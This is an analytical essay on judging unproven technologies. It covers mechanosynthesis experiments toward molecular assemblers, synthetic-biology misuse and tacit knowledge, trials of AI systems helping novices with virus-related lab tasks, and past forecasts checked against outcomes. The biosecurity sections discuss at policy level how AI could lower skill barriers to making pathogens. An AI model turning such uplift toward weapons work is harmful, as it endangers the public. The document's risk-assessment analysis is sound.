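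The committee thought that calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. The error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such factories might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory, and suggested choosing a few basic experiments that the long-term goal depended on.

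The committee's survey of biology also weakened Smalley's claim about water. One example was the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, which works in an intense electric field rather than in an ordinary watery environment.

The British answer was good enough for a minister deciding in 2004 whether to regulate assemblers, and events since have not contradicted it. The American answer was more useful for deciding whether to keep watching the field, because it explained what was missing.

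### Why errors matter so much

The National Research Council also gave a general reason why complex products are hard to build from molecules. Even if each part almost always goes in correctly, the chance of a mistake somewhere grows with the number of parts.

Suppose that each of a product's *n* parts has a probability *p* of being placed wrongly, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the product. The yield, or share of products that work, is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small.

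| Number of parts | Yield with one error per million parts | Yield with one error per billion parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 99% |
| 1 billion | effectively zero | 37% |

If a factory made one error per million parts, a product with a million parts would work about one time in three, and a product with ten million parts would work about one time in 22,000. Ten million carbon atoms would form a cube less than 50 nanometres across, far too small to see.

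The error rate of self-assembling systems is hard to reduce because the random motion that brings molecules together also causes errors. Cooling the system reduces errors but soon makes assembly unacceptably slow. A factory can avoid this limit by checking its work.

Suppose the factory builds the ten-million-part product from 10,000 modules of 1,000 parts each. About one module in a thousand contains an error. If the factory tests every module and discards the bad ones, only the 10,000 operations that join the good modules can still introduce errors. If the error rate for each of these operations is the same as for adding a single part, the yield rises from 0.005 percent to 99 percent. Even if the tests miss one faulty module in a hundred, the yield is still about 90 percent.

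So a critic cannot dismiss assemblers by multiplying an error rate by a vast number of atoms. But the calculation does show that the designer must explain how a machine would detect a misplaced atom and what it would do next. Smalley had asked Drexler about this, and Drexler answered that factories could tolerate failures by having spare parts. That was sound engineering, but nobody had tried it at this scale.

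### What experimenters had achieved by 2026

For years the experiments went badly. Freitas and Merkle had spent years calculating how to place carbon on diamond, and Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had begun as a critic, agreed to test their ideas. His group started work in 2008, but after ten months it had only a few poor images of the diamond surface, and it switched to silicon.

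More recent progress has come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with a large team. Freitas and Merkle have co-written some of its papers. By August 2025 its researchers had attached molecular tools, each carrying a fragment of one carbon and two hydrogen atoms, to silicon, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by one of the researchers.

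In May 2026 the company reported building with such tools. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, turned this arrangement round, moving a flat silicon chip over tall molecules that stood on a surface below. Each molecule could form an image of the chip and also deliver a pair of carbon atoms to it. They worked in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, as follows:

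1. They coated the chip with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, then used pulses of voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms at the chosen spot.
2. They stripped a protective iodine atom from the tool, which exposed its carbon pair.
3. They switched the voltage off and moved the chip toward the tool, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt until the carbon bonded to the silicon.
4. They pulled the chip away. The carbon pair broke off the tool and stayed on the chip.

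The first step, placing a pair of carbon atoms, succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. Three further steps, which added pairs next to or on top of earlier ones, succeeded 84 to 97 percent of the time. The researchers placed nine pairs in the shape of an X and extended some pairs into chains of four atoms.

This result refutes Smalley's general claim. A simple push and pull in a vacuum produced the intended reaction most of the time, without water or anything like an enzyme. But Smalley was right that pushing molecules together is not enough. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, without preparing a spot for the carbon. The tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The researchers could rarely control more than about five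 steps in a row.

Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool for removing silicon. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which grips the fragment more tightly, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. They credit this result to the single-atom change, though they had also altered the legs. In a first, simple error correction, they used the same tool to remove a silicon atom that an earlier step had left loose on the surface.

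These numbers are impressive for chemistry but very low for manufacturing. At 93 percent per step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts unless someone corrected the mistakes. Even 163 successes in a row are consistent with a true error rate of nearly 2 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million successes in a row.

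The carbon experiment also shows why calculations alone could not have settled the argument. For a delivery to work, the carbon's bond to the tool must break before its bond to the chip. Using simplified models, Cowie and colleagues calculated that the two bonds were almost equally strong, with the bond to the tool very slightly stronger. In the experiment, however, the bond to the tool nearly always broke first.

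The company hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and keeps the data behind the silicon-removal work private, so other labs need to repeat the results. In Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, one of the company's scientists presents the 2026 work as resolving a question of feasibility. That is fair if the question is whether mechanosynthesis can add and remove chosen atoms, but not if it is whether assemblers are possible. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic overview, makes the same distinction.

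Automation may speed this work up. In September 2026, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory described an AI system that moves individual molecules to build custom materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Such software could spare experimenters many hours at the microscope, but it does not by itself add to the list of reliable reactions.

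### Assessing a theory that nobody has demonstrated

"Is a molecular assembler possible?" was a poor question to put to a committee, because the answer depends on several separate claims, some much better supported than others. An assessor can list these claims and record the evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A tool can add or remove chosen atoms by mechanical force | Strong, for a few reactions on silicon in a cold vacuum |
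| Many steps can follow one another | A pattern of 18 carbon atoms; about ten silicon atoms removed in sequence |
| Enough different reactions work to make useful products | Carbon pairs added; hydrogen and silicon removed |
| A machine can reload its tools | Calculations only; the 2026 carbon experiments used a fresh tool for each delivery |
| Assemblers can build moving parts, and then other assemblers | Calculations only |
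| Trillions of arms can work together, fast and almost without error | Calculations only |
| Replicators can survive and feed outdoors | Bacteria do it; no design for a machine that could |

If the Royal Society had drawn up such a list in 2004, it could have been just as sceptical about the near future without suggesting that the whole idea lacked evidence. A list also stops enthusiasts from treating success in the first row as success in the fifth.

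The claim that a molecular assembler is physically possible and the claim that engineers could build one starting from today's tools need different kinds of evidence. Physicists can say whether a law of physics forbids the machine, and none has identified one that does. Experimenters can best judge the second claim, because they know which surfaces they can image and which probe tips break. The theorists' years of work on diamond would have been more useful if an experimenter like Moriarty had joined them at the start.

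Assessing the feared outcome separately from the technology also helps. Grey goo depends on the claim in the last row of the table, which has the least support, but cheap weapons depend only on the claims in the rows above it. Rejecting grey goo therefore does little to show whether assemblers would be safe.

An honest assessor has to say when the evidence can't settle the question, as the American committee did. "Cannot be predicted" is a frustrating answer for a government, but it becomes useful if it comes with a list of results that would change it. The experts whom Open Philanthropy consulted thought that, unless somebody ran a secret crash programme, a sudden dangerous advance would be very unlikely to surprise anyone following the field closely. Because that reassurance depends on someone following the field, a government could pay a few specialists to track the experiments, and order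 a new review when a laboratory reloads a tool and uses it again, or builds a part that moves.

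## Judging who could misuse a technology: synthetic biology

The argument about assemblers was over whether they could be built at all. Dangerous viruses and bacteria already exist, so officials assessing synthetic biology had to judge who could make or alter them. For years they based this mainly on what people could buy and what had been published. A few social scientists objected that this ignored skill. Since 2025, experimenters have tested part of that objection by giving novices in a laboratory an AI system to work with.

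### How officials framed the danger

Soon after the September 11 attacks in 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress, killing five people. Fear of more such attacks shaped the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* calls it the most influential document on biosecurity since those attacks.

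Fink's committee wrote that the equipment and expertise were available all over the world, and that it was "futile" to hope to lock up pathogens as governments lock up nuclear material. It wanted scientists to pause before doing certain experiments instead. The Fink report lists seven classes that need review first, those that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
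- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

Scientists would declare such an experiment on a form they already filled in for work with recombinant DNA. One of about 400 local biosafety committees would read the form and pass hard cases to a national committee. These committees were part of a system that grew out of the gene-splicing debates of the 1970s. Journals would review papers voluntarily, because Fink's committee feared that a vague category of "sensitive but unclassified" results would drive scientists away from research on defences. The committee admitted that an American system would protect little unless other countries adopted it too.

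The committee also asked for a board of scientists and security experts to advise the government, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity began work in 2005. Its best-known case came in 2011, when Dutch and American teams produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. The board advised against publishing the work in full, then reversed itself after consultations at the World Health Organization (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, 2014). The strains already existed when the board reviewed the work, a difficulty Fink's committee had foreseen and the reason it wanted review to begin with the design of an experiment.

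In 2010, the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues sent President Obama 18 recommendations on synthetic biology, but concluded that the field needed no new regulations. It endorsed neither a moratorium nor "unfettered freedom for scientific exploration", according to Scientific American's *US report sets ground rules for artificial life*. The commission called its middle course "prudent vigilance", an ongoing effort to watch for harms and reduce them as they appear. On the day the recommendations were published, *Bioethics Commission on Synthetic Biology* (Darnovsky, 2010) reported that 58 public interest groups from 22 countries had called them "deeply flawed".

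Prudent vigilance is a reasonable policy for a young field because it delays strict rules until people know more. But nobody can watch everything, so somebody has to decide what to watch. The official reports mostly directed attention to materials, DNA sequences and published methods.

### Five "myths"

Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, then at King's College London, had spent years attending meetings on synthetic biology and biological weapons, where they kept hearing the same five assumptions. They called these assumptions myths because people repeated them without evidence, though they accepted that a threat existed.

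1. **Synthetic biology makes biology easy for anyone.** Professional laboratories were still struggling to make standard biological parts work reliably. In iGEM, a student competition in engineering organisms, teams relied on senior scientists for guidance. One student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics.
2. **Amateur biologists could supply terrorists with knowledge and tools.** The main amateur network had more than 2,000 members, but far fewer did experiments regularly, and those who did sophisticated work were mostly trained biologists. Many community laboratories had strict rules about access.
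3. **Cheap DNA makes pathogens easy to create.** Companies could not make every sequence that a customer might want, and the price had stayed at about 30 cents per DNA letter since 2008. A complete genome is also not yet a working virus. Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of weapons programmes, interviewed the scientists who synthesised poliovirus in 2002 and learned that one crucial step depended on craft skill. Their published method gave no hint of this.
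4. **Terrorists could design radically new pathogens.** The two experiments that people cited most often did not involve design. The bird flu mutations arose without the researchers choosing them, and a team that altered a mouse virus for pest control was surprised when it became lethal. Soviet scientists found that giving a bacterium one dangerous trait often cost it another.
5. **Terrorists want biological weapons that kill on a huge scale.** The three confirmed attempts to use biological agents against people were small. A cult in Oregon made voters ill in 1984, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly between 1990 and 1995, and the anthrax letters followed in 2001.

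The evidence is strongest on the first two points, where the researchers could draw on close observation of students and amateurs. The argument about price is weaker, because a price that has stalled can start falling again. The reply to the fourth myth is reassuring about terrorists, but it makes accidents more worrying because it relies on a dangerous result that nobody intended.

The fifth reply is the least convincing. Jefferson and colleagues say all three attempts were meant to cause panic and disruption rather than a large death toll. Yet Aum had a well-equipped laboratory, tried to spread anthrax over parts of Tokyo, and in 1995 released nerve gas on the city's underground. Its failure to make anybody ill with a biological agent is evidence of limited ability, but only weak evidence that such groups do not want to kill many people.

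Jefferson and colleagues also noticed that the field's promises and dangers rested on the same claim, that engineers could make biology easy, which would give amateurs both the benefits and the means of harm. Promoters who exaggerated the promise therefore tended to exaggerate the threat too. The researchers conceded that their own discipline also had an interest, because a world that depends on social complexity needs people to study it.

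### Tacit knowledge and the weapons programmes

Their main objection to the official reports concerned tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully convey in written instructions. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Jefferson and colleagues divide it into three kinds:

- Weak tacit knowledge is what an expert could write down but has not. A cook who never mentions that the butter should be soft is keeping this kind of knowledge, usually without meaning to.
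- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the hands and senses. Members of one amateur group reported that experienced colleagues had needed weeks to learn to measure tiny volumes of liquid properly.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members have learned to combine their specialities. No single member has all of it, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up.

The best evidence that hands-on experience matters comes from governments that tried to make biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that designed it to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant received samples and detailed instructions, but its staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the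 process to local equipment and conditions then took three more years of tests. The whole transfer took five years, and the result differed from the original.

These were specialists with a state budget, the correct instructions and no need to hide from the police. If they struggled, a small group with a downloaded paper would probably struggle more. The Fink report noted that the wartime American programme employed 3,900 people at its peak and the Soviet one more than 60,000 by the early 1990s, yet it said that terrorist groups could now obtain the capability easily.

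Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, searched for the term "tacit knowledge" in six leading reports, including those by Fink's committee, the advisory board and the bioethics commission, and found it in none of them. They also compared two articles by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker. His 2006 article, which didn't mention the idea, had 96 citations, while his 2011 article, which discussed it at length, had five. The comparison exaggerates the neglect because the older article had five more years to collect citations, but the gap is still large.

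Marris and colleagues attributed the silence to what each institution stood to lose. Promoters of synthetic biology did not want to hear that the work would still require craft skill, and security experts did not want to hear that published papers were less dangerous than they had claimed. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove. Committees may also have watched materials and papers because these were things they had some means of controlling.

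### The case that the barrier is falling

Three published experiments seemed to support the opposite view. In 2002 a team led by Eckard Wimmer made infectious poliovirus from a published sequence and mail-order DNA. In 2005 American government scientists reported reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, thought to have killed about 50 million people. In 2017 a Canadian laboratory disclosed that it had synthesised horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox whose genome is far larger than poliovirus's.

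All three teams were expert and well equipped, so their success is weak evidence of what amateurs could do. But locking up samples protects less than it used to, because a skilled laboratory may no longer need one. Techniques that only the best laboratories can manage also tend to reach ordinary ones in time, so the skill barriers that the 2014 critics described can fall.

The small number of attacks is weak evidence about how hard an attack would be. If three groups had each seriously tried to cause mass deaths, each with a 60 percent chance of success, all three would still fail about 6 percent of the time. Of the three attempts that Jefferson and colleagues list, perhaps only Aum's had that aim, and one group's failure can't establish that the task is nearly impossible.

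American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet attacks are extremely rare, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out. That is reassuring about biologists, but if attacks are rare because few skilled people want to carry them out, giving the skills to many more people could raise the risk a good deal.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, dispute the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier to misuse. They argue that critics use the term for both easy and hard skills. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that some kinds of harm require only the easier skills, so inexperience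 is not a reliable safeguard.

They cite iGEM too, in which 7,500 students compete each year. The critics had used the same competition to show how much help students need. Both readings are fair, because a student can become competent quickly with a good teacher nearby, but the two sides disagree about whether anything can replace the teacher.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think AI can already give novices knowledge that was thought to require hands-on experience. They argue that much of this "tacit" knowledge can be put into words, and that safety assessments that treat it as a barrier to misuse give false reassurance. Their evidence came from conversations with three models released in 2024, whose guidance they judged accurate. A novice needs accurate guidance to succeed, but a conversation cannot show whether the novice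 would understand it, notice an error or carry out the work.

### Novices with an AI system in the laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge would help people do laboratory work.

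The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received training in safety and in using AI but none in laboratory technique, and the people who assessed their samples did not know which group each participant was in.

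Four of the 77 novices who used AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who did not (6.6 percent). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a companion study by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts and practised forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI users and 12 percent of the others to succeed. They had overestimated both the novices' ability and how much the AI would help.

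This result leaves open whether AI made a difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Among AI users, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other participants, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was also higher among AI users. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

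The trial provides evidence for both sides of the debate over tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. But more than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher, even though the researchers had expected the task to be hard for novices because it depends on careful technique and a trained eye.

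Tests on computers gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. On one set of long virology questions, however, novices with and without AI scored about the same. One possible explanation for the difference between computer and laboratory results is that AI gives novices knowledge that they lack the manual skill to use.

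A later analysis of the laboratory trial complicates that conclusion. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the AI users' notebooks and conversations for one task. By the original count, 56 people had chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, which would make the success rate 12 out of 29, or 41 percent.

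So bad advice that the novices failed to catch explains some of what had looked like a lack of manual skill. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so 41 percent is probably too high for the whole group. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

The trial ended in August 2025, but its results appeared in February 2026, after companies had released newer models. Written tests are faster but become less informative over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology questions no longer distinguish one model from another, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult questions. In November 2026 OpenAI published a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks. It reasoned in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that older tests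 may miss the ambiguous images and failed experiments of ordinary work.

### How much of the tacit knowledge argument survives

Weak tacit knowledge is becoming a poor barrier to misuse, because an AI model can supply details that an expert forgot to write down and answer questions when something goes wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices cannot tell good advice from bad, and the notebooks support her claim for mid-2025. But this will prevent less misuse as AI models give less bad advice, and their advice is already improving.

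Learning hands-on skills still slows people down, though for basic techniques the delay may be weeks rather than years. Automation may eventually let some people avoid the hands-on work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan and run experiments on DNA from requests in ordinary language. The person making a request needs less skill because other people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and stepped in when some equipment failed.

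The argument about collective knowledge has held up better, partly because nobody has tested it in this way. Participants in the Boston trial worked alone, in a laboratory that others had equipped, on separate tasks that they never had to combine into one project. The trial does not show whether AI would help a group organise a long secret programme, which is the subject of the Soviet history. That history mostly concerns large-scale weapons, so it is weaker evidence about a smaller project with a contagious agent.

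The need for tacit knowledge does little to stop people who already have it. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters. An assessor who considered only hobbyists would have missed trained insiders like him.

### Putting people and institutions into the assessment

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends judging a new technology by its effect on a whole weapons programme rather than on one stage. A hypothetical example supports this. If a project has six stages and a group has a 30 percent chance of getting through each, the group will complete all six about once in 1,400 attempts. A tool that raises the chance at one stage to 90 percent improves this to about once in 460. A tool that makes success at every stage just 1.4 times as likely, the figure estimated in the Boston trial, improves it to about once in 180.

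A large gain on one test can therefore matter less than a small gain at every stage. This calculation assumes that the stages are independent, but real stages are not. In the trial, 1.4-fold gains on each of three independent tasks would have multiplied to 2.7-fold, but Hong and colleagues estimated only about 1.3-fold for the core sequence. Capable people may tend to pass every stage with or without help.

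The risk of misuse depends as much on how many people try as on their chance of success, and an assessor cannot estimate that number from a list of materials and published papers. The assessor also needs to ask who might want to do harm, what they already know, whom they could recruit, how long they could work unnoticed, and which of these the technology changes. The answers will differ for a lone novice, a trained insider, a cult and a government, so a single verdict on "access" hides the differences.

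Novices, insiders and governments also require different precautions. Screening DNA orders may stop a novice but do little about an insider with a legitimate account, whose colleagues and employer are better placed to notice trouble. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favours export controls against governments, along with inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. Export controls force a secret programme to use equipment that fits together badly. The people who run automated laboratories can also check what a customer wants done and refuse to do it.

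## Comparing old forecasts with what happened

People who assessed molecular assemblers and synthetic biology often had to judge whether a danger was possible and estimate when it would arrive. Many of the dates they gave have now passed, so anyone can check them against what happened.

### Dates for the assembler

Drexler's 1986 window of ten to fifty years was too wide to be much help to governments deciding when to act. He was more exact in 1993, when *Wired* magazine asked 100 people to name the wonders of technology. According to Elon University's database of old predictions, he answered that around 2015 devices would shrink to "molecular dimensions" and a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket. A good phone in 2015 could roughly match one of those supercomputers.

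The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology made bolder forecasts. In August 2003 its research director, Chris Phoenix, saw "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years, according to a summary of his article. Seventeen months later his colleague Treder (2005), in *A Time to Prepare*, wrote that it might arrive by 2010, likely would by 2015 and "almost certainly" would by 2020. This put near certainty thirteen years earlier than Phoenix had. Treder relied on theory, arguing that nobody had found a flaw in it and that recent research suggested a self-copying factory might be simpler than a computer's processor.

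He repeated the later dates in *Predicting the Future* (November 2006), where he also advised readers to put less trust in predictions about the more distant future. Nobody had built such a factory by 2020, and nobody has since.

The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology desktop factories timing debated* records a more accurate forecast from a sceptic, William Price, a professor of nanotechnology in Sydney. While Treder was touring Australia in the mid-2000s, Price said that desktop factories might be possible but technical problems would keep them more than 15 years away. He was right, though his forecast was easier to make because he did not have to say when the factories would arrive.

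### A trillion dollars by 2015

Nanotechnology's best-known forecast came from a National Science Foundation workshop in 2000, which estimated that the world market for the technology would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. Roco, who had proposed the national programme to the White House, described this in *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* (2003) as the value of products in which nanotechnology would play "a key role", and expected about 2 million people to work on them. A white paper by the consulting firm Cientifica later misreported the workforce as 200 million.

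The foundation eventually announced that the forecast had come true two years early. It had partly funded a survey by the firm Lux Research that put worldwide revenue from "nano-enabled" products at $339 billion in 2010, $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013, according to Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*.

This forecast was easy to meet because analysts counted the full price of any product with a nanoscale part. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* cites Cientifica's example of a drug that costs $100 a dose and contains 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial. The total included the whole $100, a thousand times the value of the nanomaterial. Under Lux's method, the full price of a Chevrolet was counted if one component contained nanoparticles.

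This made the workshop's $1 trillion forecast easy to meet. In 2004 Lux had predicted $2.6 trillion of such products by 2014, or 15 percent of the world's manufacturing output. On those figures, $1 trillion is roughly 6 percent. The forecast would therefore come true once about 6 percent of manufacturing output, by value, contained something nanoscale, even if it was only a scratch-resistant coating.

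The definition also shifted. *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* referred to $1 trillion of products "affected by nanotechnology", a looser test than Roco's "key role". Neither test sets a minimum contribution from nanotechnology. In *The Nanotechnology "Industry"*, Harper quotes a US advisory panel that said anyone defining such an industry must set and defend "a threshold contribution level", but the panel declined to choose one.

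Narrower definitions gave far smaller market figures. A 2010 report forecast sales of $26 billion for 2015, including more than $19 billion from nanomaterials (Nanowerk, 2010). The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Impact of the NNI on the U.S. economy* records that, in the 2017 economic census, some 3,700 American companies that described their main business as nanotechnology research and development reported revenue of $42 billion. The initiative considers that count too narrow because it leaves out companies that use nanotechnology but describe their main business differently.

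IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* reasonably argued that broad counts of nanotechnology's economic value are not always hype. The fatty nanoparticles that carry the RNA in some COVID-19 vaccines are a small part of each dose, but those vaccines would not work without them. A fair count would estimate how much less a product would be worth without its nanoscale part. This is difficult, but it would measure what the nanotechnology contributes.

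Even with generous counting, some forecasts fell short. To reach Lux's forecast of $2.6 trillion in 2014, revenue would have had to multiply by about two and a half in a single year, when it had been growing by less than 50% a year. The committee that reviewed the national programme had been wary of the figure, writing in the National Research Council's *Economic Impact* (2006) that it "could not verify the basis for these estimates".

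### When will chips reach the size of atoms?

The same National Research Council committee made a more careful projection about computer chips. In 2006 the newest factories could make wires 90 nanometres wide. The committee calculated that if manufacturers kept halving the smallest dimension about every five years, they would work at atomic scale in about 40 years. The arithmetic is right, since eight halvings take 90 nanometres down to 0.35, and a silicon atom is roughly 0.2 nanometres across.

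By 2026, four halvings should have narrowed the wires to about 5.6 nanometres. Manufacturers sell chips called "2-nanometre", a generation name that no longer describes the width of anything on the chip. In the industry's planning document, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, this generation's wires repeat about every 20 nanometres, so each is about 10 nanometres wide. Some companies' wires are wider.

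| | 2006 | Projected for 2026 | Actual, about 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest wires | 90 nm | 5.6 nm | about 10 nm |
| Halvings since 2006 | – | 4 | a little over 3 |
| Years per halving | – | 5 | about 6.3 |

Wires are therefore nearly one halving behind. At their actual pace, they would reach atomic size in the late 2050s rather than 2046. The transistor has shrunk much less. The committee's example was a gate 40 nanometres long, and the roadmap's figure for the current generation is about 14. That is one and a half halvings in twenty years.

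The committee's forecast depended on a condition that has not held, so it doesn't count as a failed forecast. The committee also said that the trend might break because silicon transistors stop working as they approach atomic size, or because companies might lose the incentive to continue. This makes the forecast one of the most useful of the period, since a reader in 2026 can see which assumption failed and work out a new date. Even if atomic lithography arrived on schedule, it would be a way of carving patterns into a surface, far short of a machine that builds other machines.

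### Toxic particles, algae and bioterrorism

The warnings about nanoparticles have held up well. In 2003 Roco wrote that manufactured nanostructures might be riskier than natural ones because of their special composition, reactivity and uniformity. The following year the Royal Society's report singled out carbon nanotubes, which are long, thin fibres shaped like asbestos. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues at Edinburgh found that long nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused inflammation much like that from asbestos. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

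These warnings were hedged with "may" and gave no dates, so they were harder to prove wrong than Treder's forecast. They also covered only a few kinds of particle, and the results for nanotubes do not show that nanomaterials in general are dangerous. But the warnings described a mechanism, and toxicologists found it when they tested for it.

Synthetic biology's most prominent promise was cheap fuel. In March 2018 ExxonMobil and Synthetic Genomics, a company Venter co-founded, said they aimed to be technically able to produce 10,000 barrels of algae fuel a day by 2025. They had reason for optimism because their researchers had roughly doubled the oil content of their algae. The target was also modest, about one ten-thousandth of world oil use. But ExxonMobil had stopped funding the work by early 2023, and no plant produces algae fuel at that scale. A strain that does well in a laboratory still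 has to survive in large outdoor ponds, and its fuel has to compete with petroleum on price.

The most prominent prediction of bioterrorism by a specific date came from a commission led by two former US senators, Bob Graham and Jim Talent. In December 2008, it warned that terrorists were more likely than not to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that the weapon would probably be biological. The commission repeated the warning a year later (Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, 2010). According to the Arms Control Association, the prediction drew more attention and criticism than any of the commission's recommendations.

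No terrorist caused mass deaths with a biological or nuclear weapon in those five years, but it is hard to say whether the forecast failed. The forecast opened with the words "unless the world community acts decisively", so the commission's defenders can credit governments with preventing such deaths. Accounts also differ on which weapons it covered. *Statement of Senator Bob Graham* included chemical and radiological ones, while the Arms Control Association described the prediction as one about biological or nuclear weapons. In April 2013 somebody posted letters containing ricin, a poison made from castor beans, to President Obama and a senator. Nobody fell ill, but on a literal reading somebody had used a biological toxin for terrorism before the deadline.

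The astronomer Martin Rees tried harder to be precise. He bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that one act of bioterror or "bioerror" would claim a million casualties inside six months, and that those six months would begin by the end of 2020. The Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* gives the full terms. Rees has a strong claim to the money if COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, as does Pinker if it came from an animal market, but nobody has established its origin. The bet was still unsettled when UnHerd wrote about it after the deadline, and in June 2021 the two men were still discussing it in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021). They had agreed on the date, the number of casualties and the stake, but not on what to do if the cause stayed unknown.

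### Forecasts of AI that ran slow

Most of these forecasts overestimated the pace of progress, but forecasters of AI have often underestimated it. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best AI model at the time solved about 7 percent of them. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. A Google model reached 50 percent in June 2022, making almost four years of expected progress in less than one year.

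The Forecasting Research Institute found the same error in a tournament it ran in 2022. Generalists with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

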